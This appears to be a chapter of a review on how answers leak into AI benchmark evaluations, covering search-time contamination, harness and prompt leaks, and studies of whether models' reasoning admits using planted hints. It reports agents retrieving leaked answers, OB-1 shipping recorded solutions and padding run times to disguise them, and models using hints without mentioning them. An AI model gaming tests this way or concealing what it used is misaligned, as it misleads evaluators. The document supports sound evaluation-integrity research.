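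Test authors try to prevent this by restricting access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, but users have to get access before they can see the questions. However, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that other users had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI companies keep test material out of their training data. Questions also appear on exam-preparation sites, flashcards and forums, and in research papers that print examples.

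Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked how easy such material is to find. They ran 40 queries about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified through one search service. For 35 of the queries, the top ten results included a page related to the task. Seven queries led directly to the solution and another 23 to part of it.

An opportunity to find the answer doesn't prove that an agent found it. Yang and colleagues also audited nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. The route to outside answers was open in seven and partly open in two, but they confirmed no case of retrieval. Both results depend on their strict standard of proof, since they counted a route as closed only if the evidence was complete. The leaderboard's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports eight cases on AssistantBench,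 one of the nine benchmarks, in which agents found the reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The later audit may therefore have left out some leaks.

### Three agents, three benchmarks

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity. They chose Perplexity because its developer interface let them block websites, allow only certain websites, and filter pages by date. They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face link containing the benchmark's name.

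| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Their summary figure of about 3% fits HLE best. Over all the runs together, the rate was 2.1%.

The detector was crude, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. It missed copies on other websites and copies with unusual names. It could also raise false alarms. For HLE, it looked for the letters "hle" anywhere in the link, so a dataset link containing the word "athletes" would match. A matching link also doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer to its question.

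Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Han and colleagues suspected that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The low retrieval rate is little evidence about leaks from other sources, such as the exam pages that Gemini Deep Research visited when Wang and colleagues tested it on MedQA.

On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the leaked questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every leaked question right, but they did so well on the others that the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the leaked questions, and sometimes worse.

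Leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the overall HLE score by about half a point (3.4% of the questions times 15 points). Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter on such a hard test, where OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that ranking, but it could change a closer one.

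### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues then ran the benchmarks under five conditions:

- Default: the agent could search the whole web.
- No search: the agent had to answer without any web pages.
- Hugging Face blocked: the rest of the web stayed open.
- Only Hugging Face: the agent could search no other site.
- Date cutoff: the search tool was set to return only pages from before the benchmark's release.

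Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain, as expected, because so few questions had leaked there. The rest came from other websites, but the experiment can't show how much was due to legitimate research and how much to copies of the test on those sites.

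With the date cutoff, scores on these two benchmarks were well above the scores without search but below the default scores. Han and colleagues infer that pages published after the benchmarks' release had helped, perhaps because some contained the questions. This is plausible, but a date cutoff also removes new research that an agent could properly use.

GPQA scores hardly changed under any of the five conditions. The models could apparently answer most of its questions without the web, so leaked answers helped little. Some agents did worse on leaked GPQA questions than on the others, but the leaked questions may have been harder. The blocking experiment supports this explanation, because Sonar Deep Research lost accuracy on its leaked GPQA questions when it could no longer reach Hugging Face, an effect that the comparison between different questions had hidden.

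### Why date filters let answers through

Perplexity's date filter relies on each page's recorded date and may let a page through if that date is missing. Filters on ordinary search engines have similar problems. The best evidence comes from forecasting tests, in which a model uses only pages from before a cutoff date to predict events that have already happened.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages dated before each question opened. They collected about 39,000 pages through Google and 34,000 through DuckDuckGo, and used a language model to check each page for information from after the question opened.

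| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A strong hint from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

They describe four ways in which this happened:

- Somebody had updated an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article had new links beside it. A 2016 article appeared with a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
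- The page gave the wrong date. One claimed that its last update was in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there hadn't been one.

The third problem also gets past a harness that checks the date printed on each page, and no date check would catch a recent link beside a properly dated article.

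Searches with older cutoff dates leaked more, probably because the pages had more time to change after the cutoff. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the cutoff when it was set in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was set in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked information affected forecasts on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave the answer away. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong hints or the answer.

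The clean pages were almost useless to this model, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because these questions were known to leak and the model received an average of 4.8 revealing pages without the dozens of harmless ones that would normally surround them. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so if it misread a page as revealing the answer, the same mistake could have affected its forecast. This is less worrying because the model was fairly reliable at recognising direct answers when its judgments were compared with human labels on 134 pages.

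### Link, question and answer

Finding a link, finding the question and finding the answer are different events, and Wang and colleagues tracked them separately. They ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions, 6,803 in all, and looked for three grades of leak:

1. A telltale link appears in the search results. The detector compares each link with a list of dataset names, data-sharing sites and exam sites.
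2. A page contains the question but not the answer. The detector finds the longest piece of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. A page contains both. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and has to find long passages of the original question together with the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

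The third detector rarely raised false alarms. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of its findings on MedQA and with all of them on part of Medbullets, a set of practice questions. It missed about one in six of the leaks that people found in Medbullets.

The table below compares the agent's accuracy at the moment of a leak with its accuracy one turn later. A turn is one round of reasoning and searching.

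| Benchmark | Questions with answer found | Before and after finding the answer | Before and after a telltale link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% of 1,273 | 7.7% → 89.7% | 48.4% → 30.9% |
| MMLU, medical part | 7.7% of 544 | 17.9% → 82.1% | 52.7% → 36.9% |
| MedMCQA | 24.3% of 2,089 | 19.3% → 79.5% | 27.7% → 16.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% of 2,450 | 8.0% → 48.0% | 7.1% → 6.2% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 2.0% of 149 | 20.0% → 100% | 9.9% → 7.8% |
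| Medbullets | 3.0% of 298 | 0% → 80.0% | 25.3% → 16.2% |

The jump from 7.7% to 89.7% on MedQA overstates the leak's effect, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer. The 7.7% is therefore not what the agent would have scored without the leak. With web search switched off, it answered 89.0% of all the MedQA questions correctly. It ended up with the right answer to 33 of the 34 leaked questions. If it would have answered 89% of those correctly anyway, the leak added about 0.2 percentage points to its overall score. Using 7.7% as the baseline would give 2.4 points.

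On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the leak probably mattered more. The agent found the answers to 507 questions and got 95% of those questions right. It scored 72.5% overall without search and 87.3% with it. If it would have got 72.5% of the leaked questions right without the leak, the leak accounts for about 5 of the 15 points gained. Ordinary web pages would presumably have helped with some of those questions, which would make the figure smaller. The figure would be larger if the leaked questions were unusually hard.

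Wang and colleagues left out the questions with a telltale link to estimate that leaks inflated HLE scores by up to 4 points. The same method applied to MedMCQA would suggest that leaks lowered the score by 3 points, even though the agent had found a quarter of the answers. The questions without telltale links were probably easier, so this method could overstate or understate the effect of leaks.

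They also estimated how each grade of leak affected how quickly the agent reached a correct answer, using the hazard ratio. This compares the chance of reaching a correct answer on the next turn among runs that haven't yet reached one. After finding the answer, the agent was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach a correct answer on a given turn, depending on the benchmark. The highest ratio, for HLE, is based on only five leaks and could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 32. After a telltale link, the agent was less likely to reach a correct answer on five of the six benchmarks, with ratios from 0.45 to 0.85, although the result for Medbullets could be chance.

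We can't conclude that telltale links make an agent worse, because hard questions lead to longer searches, which turn up more links of every kind. The list of suspicious terms also includes ordinary words such as "test" and "question", so a link to a page about a blood test might match. Wang and colleagues treat these links as a sign that the agent was looking for the dataset, but a link in the results shows only what the search engine returned.

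Finding the question without its answer gave no consistent advantage either. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62% of 115 such questions right. But on four of the five benchmarks with enough cases to analyse, an agent that had found the question was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer on a given later turn.

Some websites listed the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which at first misled the agent, though it often corrected itself a turn or two later. The different order created an accidental swapped-cue test, since an agent that copies the answer's letter from such a page will choose the wrong option.

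Limiting an agent to selected sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no detected leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues report a leak rate of 78% in one place and 65% in another. These may not all have been leaks, because PubMedQA normally supplies the article's abstract with the question. An agent that finds the abstract may only be retrieving text it would normally have been given.

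### Blocking queries, links and pages

Pang and colleagues built a harness that blocks answer leaks at several points in the search process. It rejects queries that contain a benchmark's name and removes suspicious links and their snippets from the search results before the agent sees them. It also refuses to open known dataset pages or web addresses that contain the benchmark's name, and it restricts access to local files.

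An agent could still read the snippets in search results if only the pages were blocked, and filtering the results without blocking pages would let it open any address it already knows. Even the full set of filters relies on lists of names and sites, so an agent could still find a copy of a question on an unlisted forum.

With these defences on, the number of leaked BrowseComp questions that Agents-A1 answered correctly fell from about 130 to 66, out of roughly 142. For Apodex-mini, it fell from about 34 to 32, out of 42, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

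Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores in two ways after an improved check found more leaks. For its teams of agents, it blocked the leaks and reran the affected questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model still got 8 of its 11 flagged questions right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 reports that this model got 5 of its 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. For single agents, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong, which lowered Sonnet's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. That probably overcorrected, since the reruns show that a model can often answer a leaked question without the leak.

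The corrections also show that one layer of protection isn't enough. For HLE, Anthropic applied a blocklist to both searching and opening pages, had a model review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. A better detector later found three cases these steps had missed. Han and colleagues likewise recommend overlapping filters and ask developers to report which ones they used.

They also want developers of open agents to publish complete transcripts so that others can look for leaks. But they warn that published search logs can spread the test questions further, and Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving the solution records of earlier agents. Publishing is still useful, but anyone who does it should remove the questions and answers or add the transcripts to the blocklist.

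### Planting a right or a wrong answer

Blocking can also keep the agent from legitimate pages or change which pages it visits. Luo and Peng (2026) avoided this in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* by planting the leaks themselves. Their agents searched a fixed collection of documents for the answers to 135 questions. In one condition, a document contained an extra sentence with the right answer. In another, that sentence gave a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. A third condition had no extra sentence.

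The three models, all small and several generations old, scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer planted than with the wrong one. Since the two documents differed only in the planted answer, the models must have been responding to it, and not just to the presence of another source. The gap combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one, so it isn't an estimate of how much a real leak would raise scores. The experiment also doesn't measure how often agents encounter leaks on the open web.

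The planted answers also hid a difference between models. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. With the correct answers planted, it scored 0.6 points lower, effectively a tie.

Luo and Peng then split the leak across two documents, so that neither was enough on its own to answer the question. The two models they tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher when the leak contained the right answer than when it contained the wrong one. But a detector that looked for a single document matching both the question and the answer was worse than chance at telling leaked successes from honest ones. Wang and colleagues' third detector also looks for the question and answer together, so it could miss a split leak.

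### Fixed collections and new questions

Evaluators can also take the agent off the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives agents a fixed collection of documents to search for answers to BrowseComp questions. Every agent can search the same material, and the evaluators can inspect it for copies of the test. El Lahib and colleagues recommend dated snapshots of the web for forecasting tests, though they didn't test any. They also point out that one existing system restricts agents to old pages but ranks them using today's Google results, so the order could still reflect what happened later.

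In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on the BrowseComp-Plus collection after removing every document that supported the answers. They gave each model four attempts per question and counted it as correct if any attempt succeeded. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents.

The models had apparently known some answers but dropped them after failing to find confirmation. This makes blocking experiments harder to interpret, because an agent whose searches are blocked can do worse than one with no search at all. The effect should be smaller when an evaluator blocks only copies of the test, since the agent can still find ordinary evidence, but it is still a good reason to run the test without search as well.

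Fan and colleagues also wrote 335 new questions, each of which depended on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They left out major news and had people check that older pages were not enough to answer the questions. Without tools, every model they tested got less than 2% right, while one had reached 44.5% on BrowseComp. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions are unlikely to have lowered scores by being harder, because people needed about as much effort for both sets. The new questions largely removed the advantage models had from information in their training, which no blocklist can do. But the questions will get old, and Fan and colleagues have put the dataset on Hugging Face.

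## Answers supplied by the test program, the prompt or the conversation

Sometimes the people running a test, or the developers of the agent, give the model the answer in an instruction file, an error message, a worked example or a follow-up question. Cutting off the internet doesn't stop most of these leaks, and the model often can't avoid them because the test program puts them in its context.

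### Instruction files and test files on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into an isolated computer. Developers submit their own agents to its public leaderboard, so they write many of the instructions the model sees. Stein and colleagues (2026) ran an automated detector over agents' transcripts and found leaks in two submissions to version 2 of the benchmark.

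ForgeCode, an open-source coding agent, scored 81.8%. It gives the model a file of standing instructions called AGENTS.md, and some of these files contained answers. With a harness that didn't supply answers, the score fell to about 71.7%.

The leak may not explain the whole ten-point drop, because ForgeCode's harness also helps the model in legitimate ways. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do* describes a rise from about 25% to 78.4% and credits it to changes such as making the model keep a task list, limiting how long it thinks once it has a plan, and giving simple subtasks to helper agents. The model would probably score lower in a harness without these features, even if neither harness leaked answers.

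ForgeCode's developers also point out that Google reported only 68.5% with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attribute the gap to their better harness. Leaked answers could produce a similar gap, so anyone comparing harnesses has to rule them out first. The post doesn't mention answers in AGENTS.md, and it is unclear whether the runs it describes had any. ForgeCode doesn't appear to have replied directly to the accusation, and its website still advertised the 81.8% in July 2026.

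Terminal-Bench's maintainers say that ForgeCode's agent begins a run by building the AGENTS.md file itself, and that in multiple instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. If so, nobody at ForgeCode had to write the answers down, and deleting the files before a run wouldn't help, because the agent would make new ones. The evaluator would have to block the download. The maintainers changed the scores of the affected runs to zero. Like Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores, this probably removes some successes the model could have earned without the leak.

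The other submission was Pilot, from the company QuantFlow. Stein and colleagues found that the agent could read the task's test files in 415 of 429 runs (97%). These files check the agent's work, so they can reveal exactly what the scorer will accept, but the 97% figure doesn't measure how much they raised Pilot's score. According to the maintainers, QuantFlow had uploaded each task's folder of tests while setting up its agent, and said this was an accident made while adapting its internal testing code for the submission. The maintainers removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

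Stein and colleagues think much of the leakage they found was unintended. QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, since developers like to have the tests at hand while debugging. The maintainers define cheating as any case in which the submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent task-specific information, regardless of motive. This seems right for a leaderboard, where an accidental leak makes the ranking just as wrong as a deliberate one.

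### Recorded solutions inside an agent

One case on the same leaderboard looks deliberate. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes unpacking OpenBlock's agent OB-1, which was then in first place. The package contained recordings of 48 successful runs, one per task, with every command and output. The last recording was dated 6 March 2026, the day before the submission appeared on the leaderboard.

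The program identified the upcoming task from a disguised model name. It then added an instruction to the system prompt for the model to read the recording of that task and use it as guidance. It also turned down the model's reasoning effort, which saves money when the answer is already known. Finally, it waited, so that the run took between 0.8 and 1.5 times as long as the original.

Monk Z develops a rival agent, so had a reason to look for faults. But the maintainers confirm the main point, that OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and report that OpenBlock has apologised publicly. They don't mention the delay. It is the best evidence of intent in Monk Z's account, because an innocent developer would have no reason to add one.

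OB-1 also came with eight guides to particular kinds of task. Monk Z thinks such guides would be defensible if the developers disclosed them, because many good agents use specialised notes. I would judge the notes by whether they help with tasks the developers haven't seen.

A general guide to a programming language passes that test, but a ranked list of attack strings for the exact filter used in one of the tasks fails it.

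Terminal-Bench's maintainers now require full transcripts of all successful runs. An AI judge checks the transcripts, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers also dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because the solutions were public.

### A flag in a configuration file

Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, called a flag. CAISI realised that somebody had accidentally left a flag in a task's configuration file, which the agents could open, and that some agents had found it there. CAISI gives no figure for the effect on scores.

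A flag is normally good evidence of success because it is hard to guess. Every model in CAISI's tests tried guessing on at least one task, and none succeeded. But an agent that sees the flag can fake success just by repeating it, whereas an agent that copies a software fix still has to apply it correctly.

CAISI also found four Cybench solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, that relied on flags or walkthroughs from the web. Generating a new flag for each run would make the published flags useless, but it wouldn't fix the configuration leak, because the new flag would end up in the same file. The evaluator has to keep that file where the agent can't read it.

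### Error messages and notes in a control condition

In Canedo's recipe experiment, an agent sent a request to recipe software, which checked it against rules that the model was unlikely to know, such as which brands of flour are safe for people with coeliac disease. If the software rejected the request, the agent could retry a few times. Canedo compared three kinds of rejection: a generic error, a plain-English explanation of what was wrong, and the same explanation with a structured fix containing the exact values to use.

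At first, the explanations gave away those values too. Canedo rewrote them, but the gap between them and the structured fixes didn't widen as much as expected. Only then did Canedo find the notes that the harness was pasting into every prompt. These are the success rates after both repairs, with 30 attempts for each figure:

| Model | Generic error | Explanation | Explanation and structured fix |
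|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Canedo gives no scores from before the repairs, so it is impossible to say how many points each leak was worth.

Canedo found the notes only because the result was disappointing. If a leak had raised only the scores for the structured fixes, the experiment would have looked like a success, and Canedo would have had less reason to keep looking. Checking for leaks before seeing any results is safer.

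Canedo concludes that structured replies work better than prose, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. The repairs removed the exact values from the prose but left them in the structured fixes, so the two conditions now differ in content as well as format. A fair test of format would put the values in both. The original version did that and the two conditions roughly tied, but this isn't conclusive either, because the notes in the prompt revealed answers in every condition.

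It can also be hard to distinguish an explanation from an answer. On the task that required a certain brand of flour, agents succeeded in 1 of 9 attempts with the explanation and 9 of 9 with the fix. On a meringue task, they succeeded every time with either one, because the explanation that meringue shouldn't contain baking powder implies the fix. In three tasks on scaling a recipe, the explanation gave the original amount and the ratio but not their product, which the models could calculate. They succeeded in 21 of 27 attempts with the explanation and 20 of 27 with the fix. Canedo acknowledges that vaguer or more detailed explanations would have changed the results.

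### Scanning every field the model can see

Canedo also wrote a program that looks for such leaks before an experiment starts. It works in three steps:

1. It collects the correct values from the source code of the software that checks the requests, including the table of incompatible ingredients and the list of safe brands.
2. It adds a handwritten list of other giveaways, such as the ratio 1.625 and the phrase "11 eggs", which came from a worked example for one of the scaling tasks.
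3. It searches every task field that the model will see, and reports an error if it finds any of these values.

Canedo recommends running this method automatically before every round of tests. It is especially useful when the same people write the tasks and the scoring rules, because their notes on what counts as success tend to repeat what the scorer accepts.

If the answers are distinctive, such as brand names, searching for them directly should produce fewer false alarms than *AppSci-Bench*'s broader scan did. A search for a common answer such as "yes" would match too much unrelated text.

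The scan can also miss leaks. A search for "milk or cream" would miss a note suggesting "something creamy from a French dairy". A scan of the stored task fields also can't find text that the harness adds later, such as a tool output or an instruction file that the agent writes during the run. According to the maintainers, ForgeCode's agent wrote such a file. To find text added during a run, evaluators can save the exact text that the harness sends to the model in a trial run and scan that too.

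### Worked examples taken from the test

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like, a technique called few-shot prompting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that such examples included real test items in TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The leaderboard's researchers had used the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official repository, whose example file contained the items. They spent about $1,000 on runs before an automated search of the transcripts revealed the problem.

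They threw out all the results from that agent and called its accuracy figures meaningless. This was the safe choice, but it left no estimate of how much the examples had helped. They might have been able to save some of the data by dropping the leaked tasks and scoring the rest. But a worked example can also help with similar tasks, so rerunning the test with new examples would be better.

Canedo's scan might not have caught this leak, because it searches for answers, not test questions. But comparing the file of examples with the test items before the first run would have taken almost no effort.

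### Memory kept between tasks

The leaderboard's agent for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, retrieves information stored from earlier tasks. Stein and colleagues found that this retrieval step had inserted full solutions into the prompt for 107 of 307 problems (35%).

The effect on the score depends on how many of those problems the model could have solved unaided. If it could have solved 60% of them, but solved them all with the solutions in front of it, the formula from the first section gives an inflation of 0.35 × 0.40, or 14 points. The maximum inflation is 35 points, if the model could have solved none of them unaided.

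The transcript search that exposed the TAU-bench leak missed this one because it covered only four of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, and USACO wasn't among them.

If a test is meant to show that an agent learns from experience, recalling a technique from an earlier problem is part of the skill, but recalling the solution to the problem being tested is a leak. The evaluator can prevent this by removing that problem and any close copies from the agent's memory before each task. An evaluator who runs the same task several times also has to clear the memory between attempts, because the second attempt could otherwise start from the answer to the first.

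### "Are you sure?"

A tester who knows the answers can also give them away a little at a time. Suppose a tester asks multiple-choice questions with four options, accepts every right answer, and responds to every wrong one with "Are you sure?" Because the tester asks this neutral-sounding question only after wrong answers, it signals that the answer was wrong. The tester may not notice giving this cue, just as Clever Hans's questioners didn't notice theirs.

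Consider a test subject that knows nothing and guesses, but never repeats an answer. Its first guess is right 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases it hears "Are you sure?" and picks one of the three remaining options, which is right a third of the time. This adds 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, so its score rises from 25% to 50%. Asking a second time after wrong answers raises it to 75%, and a third time raises it to 100%. In general, with *n* options and *k* chances to change a wrong answer, the guesser scores

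(*k* + 1) / *n*

for any *k* up to *n* − 1.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 maths questions with four options each, then asked them to reconsider their answers. When the models weren't told whether they were right, their scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. When they were told which answers were wrong, their scores rose by between 1.1 and 7.4 points. Picking at random from the other three options would correct about a third of the errors. Some models did better than that and some did worse, so a higher score after this feedback isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning.

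This leak has affected published research. Several early studies reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that in two of these studies the harness checked each answer against the correct one and told the model to review its work and try again only if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated this with up to two reviews, then ran the test without using the correct answers. The models tested are now several generations old.

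| Model and test | First answer | Review only after wrong answers | Two reviews, correct answers not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain of 13.9 points. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two more guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of these and add 12.1 points. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points, less than the 9 that guessing would have added. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to keep its first answer.

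GSM8K's maths word problems are not multiple choice, so blind guessing would hardly help. The model still benefited from having up to three attempts, with the answer key used to stop it once it got the right answer.

Asking only after wrong answers also keeps the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 often made this mistake when it had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, and its CommonSenseQA score dropped to 41.8% (last column). That was 48 points lower than its score on the same questions when it was asked only after wrong answers.

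The simplest remedy is to score only the first answer. To measure whether a model can correct itself, the tester can ask "Are you sure?" after every answer, or have someone who doesn't know the answers ask it, as in Pfungst's blind trials.

Feedback is legitimate if the model would also get it in real use. A programmer can see that a test has failed, and real software rejects bad requests. In Canedo's experiment, agents could tell even from the generic error that they had to try something else, and they succeeded in 10% to 20% of attempts with no further information. But as Huang and colleagues point out, someone who already has the correct answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask a model.

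### Follow-up prompts that explain the task

A follow-up prompt can also supply information that the original prompt left out. Huang and colleagues found an example in an earlier study that used CommonGen-Hard, a test in which a model must write text that meets certain constraints. That study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its review prompt described the task in more detail than its first prompt.

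When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it. At least part of the reported improvement had therefore come from telling the model task requirements that were left out of the original first prompt.

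## What transcripts show about the use of leaked answers

A transcript usually shows whether a leaked answer reached the model. It shows less reliably whether the model used the answer, because a model that finds it in the prompt can use it without opening a file, running a search or mentioning what it read. Researchers have tested this by planting answers and checking the model's written reasoning, the text that most current models produce before they answer.

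### Planted answers

In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. The hint might be a professor's opinion or a block of metadata that lists a question number, a subject and an answer. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as used and check whether the model acknowledges it in its reasoning.

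In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint, using questions from GPQA and MMLU, a broad set of academic exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete.

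A model can switch to the hinted option without using the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 GPQA questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, it would have looked as if the model had used the hints on those 16 questions without saying so. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing, but METR thinks the correction is too small if a model can rule out some of the options.

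Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, and always pointed the hint at a wrong option, which made it a swapped-cue test. This also reduced the problem of chance matches, since a model that just changes its mind could pick any of the other options. There were 5,976 runs for each kind of hint. A sixth kind, which only reordered the options, changed too few answers to include here.

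| Planted hint | Runs in which it changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The metadata hint, which put an answer key in the prompt, is the closest to an accidental leak. It changed the answer in 1,531 runs (26%). In about 460 of those, or 30%, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint, so an evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed them. Across all the hints in the table, acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

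These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the ones in the table by judging whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also tried a method that searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor's opinion, this method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because models often mention the professor without saying that the opinion determined their answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it used in Young's experiment, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was looser, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Neither figure is therefore a general rate at which R1 acknowledges using a leak.

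Models acknowledge hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) estimates that someone who read only the final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledges a misleading hint.

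Leaving out a hint isn't necessarily deceptive. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning is a compressed account of what happened inside the model and may be incomplete without being false. They had three small models answer each question 128 times, then calculated the chance that at least one of *k* answers that followed the hint would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16.

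That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An evaluator who reads one run would usually see no mention of the hint. The models almost never mentioned metadata hints, even with extra attempts.

### Clues that take work to use

METR's researchers thought the hints in these experiments were too easy. A model can take an answer from a metadata tag without writing anything down. If it has to work out the answer from a clue, it will probably do some of that reasoning in writing.

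To test this, the researchers prepared 131 clues of varying difficulty. One looked like the record of a code change and gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They paired the clues with maths problems that the model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

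METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue.

OpenAI's o3 then read the reasoning, without seeing the original prompt, and judged whether the model had used a clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly judged that 96.2% of the other runs had not. It did almost as well on the easy clues, even though the models often failed to mention them, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no valid derivation leads to it.

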